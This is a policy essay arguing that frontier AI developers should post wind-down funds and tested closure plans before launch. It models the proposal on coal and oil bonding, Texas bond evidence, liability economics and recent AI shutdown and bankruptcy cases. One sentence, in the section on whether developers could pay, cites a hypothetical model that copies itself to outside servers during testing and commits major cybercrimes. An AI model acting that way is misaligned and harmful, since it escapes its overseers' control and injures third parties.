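# Requiring wind-down funds and plans before deploying frontier AI systems

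## What a wind-down fund and plan would require

The Mineral Leasing Act requires a company to post a bond before it disturbs the ground to drill for oil or gas on US federal land. The bond is meant to ensure that somebody reclaims the land, completely and on time, after the drilling stops, according to a proposed revision of the leasing regulations (Bureau of Land Management, 2026). Reclaiming a site means plugging the well, removing the structures, and reshaping and replanting the surface (Taxpayers for Common Sense, 2025). The operator gets its bond back if it does this work, and the government can spend the money on the cleanup if the operator abandons the site.

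An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer to show a regulator a tested plan for closing a frontier AI system (one at or near the limit of what current AI can do), and enough protected money to carry out the plan, before giving customers access to the system. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require large developers to document risks and report serious incidents, but not to set money aside for closing a model.

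*Financial assurance* is regulators' general term for money or a guarantee that they can use if an operator does not meet a closure duty. One form is a *bond*, which guarantees a fixed sum. The regulator releases the bond once the operator has met its duty, and the operator forfeits it otherwise. For AI, a *wind-down fund* would be financial assurance reserved for closing a system, moving its users and cleaning up incidents. The accompanying *wind-down plan* would be a tested document setting out who does what, in what order and with what money when a system is being closed. Both are meant to prevent an *orphaned system*, which is a well, mine or AI system that still needs care but has no solvent party responsible for it.

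### The life of a bond

*Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers every stage of a mining bond. The applicant describes how it will restore the land and estimates the cost. The regulator then sets the bond amount, which must be enough for the regulator to finish the job itself if necessary. This is a demanding standard because a government that takes over an abandoned pit has to hire the machines and crews that a mining company already has on site.

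The applicant posts the bond after the regulator approves the application but before it issues the permit. The bond can be cash, securities, or a promise from a *surety*, a company that agrees, for a premium, to pay or do the work if the operator does not. The operator of a large mine can proceed in stages but must post a further bond before opening each new area.

From then on, the regulator adjusts the amount when the mined area or the expected cost of restoring it changes. If the bank or surety behind a bond fails, the operator has at most 90 days to replace the bond. An operator that doesn't do so in time must stop mining coal and start reclaiming the land.

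The regulator releases the bond in stages. It may return 60 percent once the operator has refilled and regraded the pit and controlled the drainage, and a further part once plants are established. It keeps the rest until the operator's responsibility for the planting ends, typically five or ten years later. An operator who refuses to do the work or cannot do it forfeits the bond. The regulator may let the surety finish the work; otherwise it collects the money and uses it to carry out the plan. The operator owes any shortfall, and the regulator returns any surplus.

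Oil bonds are less precise because they start from flat minimums, now $150,000 for a single lease and $500,000 for all of an operator's leases in one state. The Bureau of Land Management raised these minimums in 2024 and proposed in June 2026 to lower them again. *Oil and Gas Bonding*, a bureau guide for operators, puts the average taxpayer cost of plugging one well and reclaiming the surface at $71,000, so whether a flat sum is enough depends on how many wells it covers.

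The coal sequence is the better model for AI. It starts with the plan, because nobody can estimate the cost of a closure until someone has described it. A developer would write its wind-down plan, estimate what an outsider would charge to carry it out, and post that sum before launch. The regulator would raise the amount as the customer base grew or as the developer let the system do riskier work. It could return one portion when access had ended safely, another when users had moved, and the last after a wait long enough for late incidents to surface. Forfeiture would need a *trigger*, an event agreed in advance that starts the plan or releases the fund. The trigger could be a bankruptcy filing, but a missed payment to the company that owns the servers might work better because it would probably come sooner.

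### The parts of a deployed system

Unlike a mine, which sits in one place and belongs to one operator, a deployed AI system usually runs across several companies, and its parts can shut down on different days.

The core of a frontier AI system is its *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model. They are computer files, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Serving it to the public requires servers full of specialised chips, which the developer may own or rent from a cloud company, and a layer of safety software. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, describes one such layer, made up of classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen incoming requests and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to the general public and restricts Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners, but the two share the same underlying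 model and differ in their safeguards. Anyone who obtained only the weights from a failed developer would have the model without its classifiers, which is one reason custody of the files matters so much in a closure.

Customers can reach a model through several channels. Fable 5 is available in Anthropic's own app and coding tool, through a programming interface (API) that lets other companies' software send it requests, and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Some of those partners run the service themselves, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* warns customers that they set their own end dates. A developer can also retire a model in one channel and keep it in another, as OpenAI did when it removed GPT-4o from its ChatGPT app on February 13, 2026, but left it available to developers through the API. A wind-down plan would therefore need to specify which channels to shut down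 and who controls each one.

Other companies build products on the developer's model. Those that send it ordinary requests may be able to switch to another model with little more than testing and some new code. Customers that have fine-tuned the model, meaning they have trained it further on their own data, have more to lose. OpenAI, for example, shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same schedule as the base model. Other customers run agents, which are models with tools and permissions that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. Interrupting an agent can do more harm than interrupting a chatbot. An agent that stops halfway through a database migration leaves the database in an unknown state, and its access keys keep working until somebody revokes them.

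The developer also holds accounts and conversations, which somebody has to return, transfer or delete.

Most of this describes a *hosted model*, which users reach only through servers run by the developer or its partners. Anyone can download and run the weights of an *open-weight model*. Its developer can close its own servers and take down the download page but cannot recall copies already downloaded, so no fund could pay for a complete shutdown. A fund could still pay for narrower measures, such as warning users about a dangerous flaw.

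### Three ways a deployment ends

*Retirement* is the planned end of access to a model, usually after notice. Developers routinely retire old models because they cost money and use computing capacity. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* cites the cost and complexity of keeping past models public. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Users of Claude Opus 4.5 got 60 days, from November 23, 2026 to January 22, 2027, while users of the older Opus 3 got more than six months. OpenAI's stated minimums are six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and perhaps two weeks for previews, but it may shorten any of these if safety or compliance requires it.

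These periods are company policy, and practice can differ. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, although the model's name does not mark it as a preview or a specialised variant. Still, a developer that retires a model stays in business, with revenue, engineers who know the system and, usually, a replacement to offer.

A government can also order a model withdrawn, possibly with only hours of notice. On June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government directed Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to them. The directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it closed both models to everyone. Willison (2026),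 a software developer, was running a script that queried Fable 5 about once a minute. The script got its last answer just before 9:58 pm and an error message at 9:59, a little over four and a half hours after the directive arrived. The message told users to switch to Opus 4.8, an older Claude model that the directive did not cover.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 the next day. Bove (2026) called this outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Customers had almost no time to prepare, but Anthropic never ran short of money or people, and during the standoff it trained a new classifier against the weakness that had worried the government.

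The third ending is the developer's insolvency. Character.ai, a chatbot company that investors had valued at $1 billion in 2023, filed on October 12, 2026 for Chapter 11, the US procedure that lets a firm keep operating under court supervision. The company wrote in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it hoped to find a buyer who would keep the platform running, and that it would wind the platform down if none appeared. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reported from the court filings that legal costs contributed to the company's failure, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

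The court approved bidding rules on November 4, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and a buyer emerged on December 2. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the winning bid for its platform, brand and AI models at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the cash part was $24.7 million, for a business with 21 million user accounts. A court hearing was still to come.

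This was a fairly mild case because users kept their service during the sale. The firm also ran a consumer chatbot and was not a frontier developer. Even so, the sale did not put users first. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft contract for bidders offered the assets as they stood and left out all nine conditions on user data that 39 states and the District of Columbia had requested. The process took 51 days from filing to auction result. A developer with much larger server bills might not have lasted that long without new money, and if no bidder had come forward, the closure would have had to be funded from the remaining cash.

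The case for a wind-down fund rests mainly on insolvency. In a planned retirement, the developer would normally pay from its own revenue and get the fund back. An official order can end access faster than a bankruptcy does, but a solvent developer still has income from its other models and as much time as it needs to finish the work. An insolvent developer has only until its remaining cash runs out. Creditors and the cloud company have claims on that cash, and the engineers who know how to close the system safely have every reason to look for other jobs. Voluntary promises can lapse at the same time. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for, at minimum, "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company", which covers the retirement of a model but gives no assurance if the company is liquidated.

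### What the money would pay for

The first cost is the shutdown itself, which involves bringing running agents to a safe stop, revoking their access keys, closing each customer channel, keeping records that investigators may need, and then guarding or destroying the model weights. Much of this is skilled work, and the weights may need guarding long after the last customer has left.

Moving users is a separate cost. Cutting the power is the quickest way to shut down, but users need the old system to keep running while they export their data and test a replacement, and each extra week adds to the server bills. The cost depends heavily on what alternatives are available. In June 2026, Fable 5's users could switch to another Claude model the same evening. If Character.ai had closed, its users would have had to go to another company.

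Incident cleanup is the hardest of the three to foresee. If an AI system has broken into computers or spread faulty code through customers' software, somebody must trace the affected systems, remove what the AI left behind and warn the owners. That work remains even if the developer has since failed, possibly because of the incident.

The wind-down fund would not compensate victims. Coal law separates closure from compensation. Besides posting a reclamation bond, a mine operator must carry liability insurance for injured people and damaged property, with minimum cover of $300,000 per occurrence and $500,000 in total. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) describes lawsuits seeking compensation from families who say their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform. Those families may have a far stronger moral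 claim than a customer who needs help moving a chatbot, but if they could draw on the wind-down fund, one large judgment might empty it while the servers were still running and the weights still needed protecting. A regulator can also estimate the cost of closure work from a plan, whereas damages depend on who gets hurt and what a court decides.

Some costs are hard to classify as cleanup or damages. When an underground coal mine makes the land above it sink, mining rules allow the operator's liability insurance to guarantee the repairs instead of its bond. AI incidents will raise similar questions. If an AI agent corrupts a hospital's records, stopping the agent and finding every altered file looks like cleanup, while the hospital's lost income is plainly damages. Rebuilding the records could count as either, so a rule would have to classify that cost in advance.

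## Why ask for money before deployment

Developers can already be sued if their systems injure people or if they breach contracts by abandoning customers, so a rule that also requires money in advance needs a further reason. A simple one is the worry that owners will walk away from bills they know are coming. This supports a wind-down fund better than the *judgment-proof* problem, where economists usually start: a firm that can't pay for the harm it causes has less reason to prevent it. That problem only partly supports such a fund.

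### The judgment-proof problem

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard account. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because $30,000 is all they can lose. The same is true of companies. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that plans to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may spend too little on safety if it does.

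Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, put the reasoning into a short formula. Suppose a firm has wealth *w*, an accident would cause harm *h*, and *p(x)* is the chance of an accident when the firm spends *x* on care. The best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

*x* + *p(x)* · *h*

The firm can never lose more than *w*, so it minimises something smaller:

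*x* + *p(x)* · min(*w*, *h*)

If *w* is at least as large as *h*, the two are the same. If *w* is smaller, each reduction in the chance of an accident is worth less to the firm than to everybody else, so the firm takes too little care. The gap widens as the firm gets poorer.

Suppose an AI system has a 2 percent chance of causing a $10 billion harm, and $50 million of extra testing would cut that chance to 1 percent. The testing would lower expected harm by $100 million, twice what it costs. But a developer with only $2 billion to lose would reduce its own expected loss by just $20 million, from $40 million to $20 million, so it would decline to do the testing. If new owners put in another $4 billion, the testing would reduce the firm's expected loss by $60 million, and the firm would go ahead. The testing is financially worthwhile for the firm once it has more than $5 billion to lose.

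The same distortion affects the decision to launch. Without the testing, the system carries $200 million of expected harm, of which the developer bears $40 million. A launch expected to make $100 million in profit would look attractive to the owners but leave society $100 million worse off.

A regulator that can withhold permission to launch has leverage while the developer is deciding how much to test and whether to go ahead. A court gets involved later, after an accident.

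### Securing money without raising the stakes

However, protecting money the developer already has doesn't give its owners more reason to test. If the developer with $2 billion moves $500 million of it into a protected account, the cleanup money is safe, which is worth having, but the owners still have $2 billion to lose and the testing still saves them only $20 million. Shavell reaches the same result for rules that require a minimum level of assets, which keep poorer firms out but don't change how much care is taken by firms that already qualify. The exception, which Shavell takes from a 1995 article by the economist Rohan Pitchford, is a requirement that leads owners to put new capital into the firm, as in the $4 billion case above.

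| The developer's position | Saving to the developer from testing | Does it spend $50m on testing? |
|---|---|---|
| $2bn at stake | $20m | No |
| $2bn at stake, $500m of it in a protected account | $20m | No |
| $2bn plus $4bn of new owners' capital | $60m | Yes |
| $2bn plus $8bn of insurance, with a premium that depends on testing | About $100m | Yes |

Compulsory insurance, in the last row, affects the developer's incentive to test through the premium. If the insurer can tell whether the developer has done the testing, a fair premium for $8 billion of cover is $160 million without testing and $80 million with it. Testing saves the developer $80 million on the premium and nearly $20 million in its own expected losses. If the insurer can't tell, the premium is the same either way. The developer then has slightly less to lose than it would without insurance, because it has already spent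 part of its $2 billion on the premium, so in Shavell's model compulsory cover makes firms less careful.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, says that such an insurance premium brings expected losses forward and spreads them over time, even though the firm has no more assets at risk. Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, adds that the law must require firms to buy the insurance, since a judgment-proof firm gains nothing by insuring against losses it would never pay.

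A surety bond for closure costs would also affect a developer's behaviour only through its terms. The surety could charge more for a weak wind-down plan, ask for collateral, or refuse to write the bond. A surety that takes full collateral has little to lose, so it has little reason to inspect anything, but one that risks its own money has to judge how well the developer would perform in a shutdown. Shavell points out that insurers can verify fairly cheaply that a safety device is installed but struggle to monitor conduct, such as how well a nuclear plant trains its operators. Similarly, a surety could confirm that a developer has a backup copy of its customer records, but would find it much harder to establish whether the engineers would know what to do with it in an emergency.

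A fund is therefore an imprecise way to prevent accidents. Safety rules directly govern how much care a firm takes, although Shavell notes that they depend on the regulator's ability to write good ones and don't make the firm bear the harm that remains. Large asset requirements also exclude some firms that ought to operate. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but is unlikely to, so its expected damage is about $100,000. An operator able and willing to pay that $100,000 should be in business, but a rule demanding $2 million in assets might exclude it.

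### Bills that are certain to come

Closure costs, by contrast, are certain because every hosted model eventually shuts down, though their date and size are in doubt. Care can reduce these costs but can't prevent them. The danger is that the owners collect the system's revenue and leave before the costs come due.

Suppose closing a system properly costs $300 million and the developer has posted a bond of $30 million. Finishing the job would mean spending $300 million to recover $30 million, so if the company has little else left, its owners are better off walking away. If the bond were $300 million, they would gain nothing by leaving, because the regulator would do the work with their money. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* reports that oil companies see little point in plugging wells to recover tiny bonds, so they go bankrupt and leave the wells to the government.

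Locking up existing money does change incentives here, because a firm's wealth can change between launch and closure. Its owners can pay themselves dividends, shift assets to a sister company or spend everything on training the next model, but they can't later remove the $300 million that goes into a protected account at launch.

The strength of the argument also depends on who would bear the cost. Shavell finds that financial requirements tend to do more harm than good when the potential victims are the firm's own customers, because customers who understand the risk will pay less for a risky product. A bank that buys AI services can study the developer's accounts and negotiate terms for leaving. A person with a chatbot subscription can't realistically do either, and a hospital whose network an AI agent has broken into may never have dealt with the developer. The case for requiring developers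 to set aside money is therefore strongest for safe shutdown and incident cleanup, reasonable for moving consumers to other services, and weakest for moving large corporate customers.

Owners can also escape a closure bill by selling. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that US oil and gas wells change hands frequently, and that low-revenue wells are especially likely to go to lower-revenue firms. Transferred wells keep producing similar amounts, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. Plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, which is enough to matter to a small firm. An AI developer could likewise sell an ageing product to a buyer with no money to close it, so a rule would need to make the buyer post security before the sale goes through.

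### When Texas required bonds

Texas offers the best evidence on the effects of requiring the money in advance. Until 2001, an oil or gas operator there with no significant violations in the previous 48 months could pay $100 instead of posting a bond, which was called the "good guy" option. According to the Texas House Committee on Environmental Regulation's *Interim Report 2002* (2002), officials, companies and landowners investigated the growing number of orphaned wells in 1999 and blamed three practices. Operators could put off plugging an idle well indefinitely for $100 a year. Declining wells passed to operators with lower and lower costs, some of whom ended up with no revenue to plug them. And in isolated cases, operators without bonds bought idle wells, stripped and sold the equipment, went out of business and left the wells to the state.

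The legislature responded in 2001 by requiring security from every operator. An operator could post $2 per foot of well depth, or a blanket bond of $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for up to 100 and $250,000 for more than 100. Operators could also use letters of credit or cash. A few alternatives, including a $1,000 version of the good guy option, remained available until September 2004 under tighter conditions.

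The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in Texas, began enforcing the requirement in March 2002 as each firm's annual licence came up for renewal. Because the commission assigns the renewal months, firms could not choose when the rule began to apply to them. In *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow”*, Boomhower used this staggered start to compare firms that already had to post bonds with firms that did not yet have to, and compared outcomes before and after the change.

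Many small operators left. The share of firms exiting rose by 5 to 7 percentage points, from a base of about 10 percent. In the year the rule took effect, the exit rate among the smallest fifth of firms rose from 17 to 28 percent, while the rate among the largest fifth stayed at 7 percent. Output from the smallest 80 percent of firms fell by about 5 percent once the requirement reached them. Licence renewals in neighbouring years had no measurable effect.

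Despite the departures, firms orphaned fewer wells after the rule. Exiting firms orphaned about 0.025 wells for every lease they operated, down from about 0.08 before, and the statewide total fell from roughly 16 orphaned wells a month to 3. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23 percent and well blowouts by around 69 percent, though Boomhower could measure blowouts only for the state as a whole.

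A change in oil prices or national policy should have affected Louisiana as well as Texas, so Boomhower also uses Louisiana's firms as a comparison group. He gets similar results for exits and orphaned wells and a smaller fall in blowouts, of 51 percent. The output comparison is too noisy to show much. In November 2000 the Texas commission had also begun to demand bonds for wells that had stood idle for three years. That may have contributed to the improvement, but it is a poor explanation for a sharp drop in orphaned wells more than two years later.

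Part of the improvement came from changes in which firms were drilling. *Replication data for: Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) reports that most of the small firms' lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019), a summary of the study, adds that the small drillers with the worst records left the market, while violations by large drillers did not change meaningfully.

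The bonds had these effects without covering the full cost of cleanup. At Boomhower's figure of $14,300 to plug a well and restore the site, cleaning up ten wells would cost $143,000, and a $25,000 bond would cover perhaps a fifth of that after adjusting for inflation. Even a small bond probably screened firms, because each operator had to find either the cash or a surety, bank or other backer willing to vouch for it.

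Boomhower also roughly estimated the damage from one orphaned well at $119,900, of which plugging accounts for only $8,600. Nearly all the rest is the risk to groundwater during the ten years the well is assumed to stay open before the state plugs it. Having money available immediately can therefore prevent damage far greater than the cost of the repair. The same could be true for an abandoned AI agent that still has working access keys.

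The results may not fully apply to frontier AI, because the rule mainly affected small operators, which made up most of the roughly 7,000 active in Texas. The few companies that build frontier AI systems are more like the large drillers, whose behaviour barely changed. The finding that applies best is that firms with financial security in place left fewer wells behind when they quit.

### The debate over assurance bonds

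Some economists have wanted bonds to cover far more than known closure costs. In *A Flexible Assurance Bonding System for Improved Environmental Management*, Costanza and Perrings (1990) proposed that anyone starting an activity with uncertain environmental effects should first deposit an amount equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage it might do. The deposit would earn interest, and the firm would get money back as it showed that the worst outcome had not happened or would cost less than feared. The deposit would pay for any damage that did occur.

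An assurance bond is appealing because it shifts the burden of proof to the firm. Ordinarily the public has to show that an activity is dangerous. Under a bond, the firm bears the financial cost of uncertainty about the harm its activity could cause, so it has a reason to do the research early. This would suit frontier AI, where the developer usually knows more about its system than any regulator does.

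*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1993) describes three problems with bonds. The first is liquidity, since a firm may be unable to raise a worst-case sum even for a project well worth doing. The second is moral hazard, the temptation to misbehave when someone else can't see it or bears the harm. The firm may cut corners that the regulator can't observe, and the regulator may be tempted to find fault so that it can keep the deposit. The third is legal, because courts are reluctant to enforce penalties that exceed the actual loss. According to the paper, bonds work best when the damage is well understood and reversible, the regulator can observe what the firm does, few parties are involved, the end date is fixed and the sum is fairly small.

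A worst-case bond for frontier AI would fail most of those tests. Nobody can credibly estimate the largest harm such a system might do, and a developer probably couldn't post a bond that large anyway. A fund that covers only closure does much better. There are few developers, an inspector can check whether a channel is closed or an access key revoked, and the sum can be calculated from a list of closure tasks. An independent referee could decide disputes over forfeiture, and returning any surplus, as under coal law, would address much of the worry about penalties. The liquidity objection still has some force because money in the fund can't pay for computing, and the yearly cost of posting security will matter to smaller developers.

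Incident cleanup is the difficult part because its cost is uncertain, which is also why a worst-case bond doesn't work. Hydraulic fracturing has a similar mix of predictable and unpredictable costs, and Dana and Wiseman (2015), in *A Market Approach to Regulating the Energy Revolution*, look to both bonds and insurance to cover them. An AI rule could similarly require a fund large enough for a plausible incident and rely on some combination of insurance and state backing for a catastrophe.

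### Whether frontier developers could pay

All of this assumes that a frontier developer might be unable to pay, which seems doubtful for ordinary accidents. Trout observes that, for firms with considerable assets, being unable to pay damages in full matters only when a catastrophe is large. One of the paper's examples is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

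Trout also gives reasons why frontier developers might take too little care even if they could pay for the consequences. They are racing for market share, their safety research also benefits their rivals, and young firms with venture funding tend to be overconfident. A wind-down fund would do little about any of these.

Schneier and Sanders report in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that each company filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026, amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations. At anything near that value, neither company would be judgment-proof against the $10 billion harm in the earlier example. Its owners would bear the whole loss, so spending $50 million on testing would be well worth it to them. The private cost of a disaster would be lower than its social cost only if the harm approached the value of the company.

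A valuation is a forecast of profits, though, and it can collapse. Schneier and Sanders argue that frontier models cost a great deal to train and lose their value within months, that the best ones perform much alike, and that open-source and Chinese competitors give away models that are only a few months behind. They doubt that the two companies will ever be sustainably profitable. They cite no revenue or loss figures for this, and they acknowledge "staggering" growth in use, so their essay is better evidence that the companies' future is uncertain than that they will soon fail.

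The accounts a company must publish before selling shares to the public are a much better guide for a regulator than hype or doubts about the company. Its debts matter especially, because lenders with a claim on specific assets usually get paid from those assets before other creditors do. A company can have a high valuation and still have little cash available for an orderly closure.

Character.ai fell from a $1 billion valuation to a $32 million auction price in three years. Owners have less incentive to be careful as their company loses value, so a firm that was far from judgment-proof at launch may become so only near the end, when it is too late to ask for a deposit. A developer can raise money for a wind-down fund most easily while investors are enthusiastic, which is the strongest practical reason to collect it before deployment.

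Google and Meta are in a different position because advertising pays for their AI work. Google's parent, Alphabet, reported a net profit of about $100 billion for 2024, and Meta about $62 billion. The hypothetical $300 million closure would cost either company less than two days' profit. Both could still pay if their AI products failed completely, provided the company with the money also had the wind-down duty. But a large group can place a risky product in a subsidiary that owns very little, and Shavell suggests making parent companies liable in such cases. For a wind-down duty, a binding promise from the parent to pay for the closure would serve the same purpose.

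## Why bonds for wells and mines have fallen short

Regulators have required bonds from oil, gas and mining companies for decades, and the public has still paid for much of the cleanup. In 2021 Congress set aside $4.7 billion for closing orphaned wells in the United States, and by early 2022 officials had documented more than 130,000 of them. Closing that many would cost about $9 billion at $71,000 each, the average on federal land, although shallow wells in some states cost far less. Some of these wells are older than any bonding rule, but many others had an operator with a clear duty to plug them and a bond far too small to cover the cost.

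### Minimums that stood still

Until 2024, an operator on federal land could start drilling with a bond of $10,000 for one lease or $25,000 for all its leases in a state. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, says those amounts date from the 1950s and 1960s. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimates that reclaiming a well costs $20,000 to $145,000, so the minimum bond for a lease could no longer cover even one well at the low end of that range.

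The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) raised both bond minimums in 2024, after auditors repeatedly warned that the old ones gave companies too little reason to clean up. It now proposes to restore the old minimums.

| Type of bond | Minimum | Average wells it would close, at $71,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| One lease, before 2024 and as proposed | $10,000 | 0.1 |
| One lease, since 2024 | $150,000 | 2.1 |
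| All leases in a state, before 2024 and as proposed | $25,000 | 0.4 |
| All leases in a state, since 2024 | $500,000 | 7.0 |

Many operators have never had to post the higher sums. Those with existing statewide bonds had until June 22, 2026 to reach $500,000, but BLM's *Extension of phase-in deadline for federal onshore oil and gas statewide bonds* gave them another year. On the day of the original deadline, the government announced that it wanted to restore the old minimums. BLM's *Interior Advances Revisions to Oil and Gas Leasing and Waste Prevention Rules* called the $500,000 requirement a rule "weaponized to penalize energy development". The bureau took comments until August 24 and appears not to have issued a final rule by early December, so the 2024 minimums are still the law.

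The bureau argues that high minimum bonds tie up capital and shut out small operators, because sureties charge them high premiums and ask for a lot of collateral. It also says it doesn't need a high minimum, since it can raise any bond on review. Its policy is to review every bond at least once every five years, and those of risky operators more often. An operator that refuses to post a larger bond can lose the right to obtain new leases.

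This argument has some merit, since a careful review can take account of how many wells an operator has and how deep they are. But the Bureau of Land Management must track more than 91,000 wells, a small oil company's circumstances can change greatly in five years, and a ban on new leases does little to deter a company that is leaving the business. The bureau concedes that lower minimums could weaken operators' incentive to reclaim their sites. Taxpayers for Common Sense cites a bureau estimate that the change could delay the reclamation of orphaned wells by 1,440 to 2,400 days a year, a figure that presumably adds up the delays at many sites. Critics quoted in *Proposed rule change at BLM would make it easier, cheaper to lease* (Llanes, 2026) expect taxpayers to pay more of the bills.

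A law on frontier AI could make the same mistake by naming a dollar amount for the wind-down fund, and that amount would become outdated much faster. The cost of plugging a well rises slowly with wages and steel prices, and the federal minimums took decades to become far too low. The cost of closing an AI system could change severalfold in a year. It could fall as computing gets cheaper, or rise as a product gains customers or starts running agents. Within months of the law taking effect, a fixed sum might be too high for one developer and far too low for another.

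### One bond for hundreds of wells

Before 2024, an operator could also post a single nationwide bond, with a minimum of $150,000, for any number of federal wells. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, BLM reported that the average nationwide bond covered 295 wells and came to $671 a well. That is roughly $198,000 in total, less than 1 percent of the about $21 million it would cost to close 295 average wells.

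These figures also offer a rough test of the bureau's defence. If every operator had posted only the minimum, the average would have been $508 a well. Reviews and voluntary increases together added $163 to that. BLM has since tightened its reviews. It now scores each bond by risk, sets deadlines for operators to correct a shortfall, and demands full coverage from operators with mostly idle wells. The old record is a reason to doubt that discretion can make up for a low minimum, though it doesn't prove that the new reviews will fail.

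The bureau is asking for views on whether to bring back nationwide bonds, again at $150,000. It acknowledges in its proposal that abolishing them made it easier to fit bonds to local conditions.

An AI developer would probably also want one fund for all its models, and it would have a better argument for one than the oil companies do. Each well needs its own rig and crew, so the costs add up. AI models from one developer share servers, engineers and customer records, so closing ten versions of a model costs much less than ten times as much as closing one. A shared fund would be enough for a developer that retires its models one at a time. But if the developer becomes insolvent, all its models shut down together and every customer needs to move in the same few weeks. The regulator has to make a shared fund large enough for that case and raise it whenever the developer adds a product.

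### Ageing sites sold to weaker owners

Larger offshore companies often sell properties near the end of their lives to smaller, less experienced companies, according to a proposed rule from the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM, 2026), which leases the seabed and decides how much security to demand. More than 30 companies with offshore leases have gone bankrupt since 2009.

The industry gives much the same history. IPAA's *Coalition Offshore Financial Assurance Comment Letter May 15 2026* (2026), signed by the Independent Petroleum Association of America and six allied groups, describes how the major oil companies built most of the platforms in the Gulf and then, over about four decades, sold most of their shallow-water properties to independents. In many cases the majors took the full price and hoped the buyer would still be solvent when closure was due, rather than accepting a lower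 price and making the buyer set money aside for it.

Federal law protects the public against this through joint and several liability, which lets the government require any one owner to do the whole job. A company that sells its share of a lease stays liable for every well and platform that existed at the time of the sale, though not for anything a later owner adds.

The largest test was Fieldwood Energy, which went bankrupt in 2020 with more than $7 billion in closure liabilities. The government ordered earlier owners to take over some of the abandoned properties, and a stronger company bought others. Taxpayers paid nothing, according to IPAA's letter. IPAA also says that less than 1 percent of the $17 billion in offshore liabilities involved in bankruptcies since 2009 went unrecovered, all of it from "sole liability" properties, which had no earlier owner to pursue.

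That record is far better than the one onshore, even allowing for its source, companies lobbying against bonds. But losses from properties without an earlier owner have grown recently, as BOEM acknowledges, and pursuing earlier owners can be slow. In November 2020 the government ordered ConocoPhillips, Devon and Occidental to pay for a lease left behind by the Signal Hill bankruptcy, and IPAA still described the case as contested in May 2026. During the previous rulemaking, Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog on offshore regulation, pointed out that the government had no defined procedure for ordering earlier owners to do the work. It expected confusion and legal challenges, especially where a company had sold its lease decades before.

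When an AI developer sells an ageing model, a rule could copy the offshore law and keep the seller liable for the model's closure. This would give sellers a reason to vet buyers.

Holding former owners liable would do nothing for most frontier systems, because they have only ever had one owner. In offshore terms they are all sole-liability properties, the group that has cost taxpayers money. An AI closure also cannot wait years for a court to decide which former owner should pay, because the servers may be shut down within weeks. Unlike the seller of an oil platform, the seller of a model can keep a copy of the weights, and the buyer can retrain the model or connect it to new tools. The offshore distinction between what existed at the sale and what came later would be a sensible starting point, but it is much harder to apply to a retrained model than to a steel platform.

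### The offshore rule of 2024 and its planned replacement

Most offshore companies must post a basic bond, and BOEM can demand supplemental security from those it considers risky. In 2015 GAO found that bonds and other security covered less than 8 percent of an estimated $38.2 billion in offshore closure costs, mainly because the government kept waiving the supplemental requirement.

A rule issued in April 2024 was meant to end the waivers. It excused a company only if it had an investment-grade credit rating (BBB− or better) or if the oil and gas on its lease were worth at least three times the cost of closing the site. Having a rich former owner on the lease no longer excused a company. The Interior Department expected the industry to provide $6.9 billion in new security, which companies could phase in over three years.

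The rule set each company's amount with a *percentile cost estimate*, a sum with a stated chance of covering the full cost. A P70 estimate has a 70 percent chance of being enough, and a P50 estimate has a 50 percent chance. The government calculates these estimates from what companies have reported spending on closures. For all offshore sites together, the P50 estimates total about $35 billion and the P70 estimates about $41 billion.

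BOEM proposed in March 2026 to replace P70 with P50, lower the credit threshold from BBB− to BB−, and once again excuse companies whose predecessors are financially strong. Together, these changes would remove $6.2 billion of the $7.0 billion in security that the bureau now expects the 2024 rule to require.

| Proposed change | Security affected if made alone | Share of the $7.0bn removed when all three are combined |
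|---|---|---|
| Count the strength of earlier owners | $5.8bn | 81% |
| Lower the credit threshold to BB− | about $0.3bn | 5% |
| Use P50 instead of P70 | $2.1bn | 3% |

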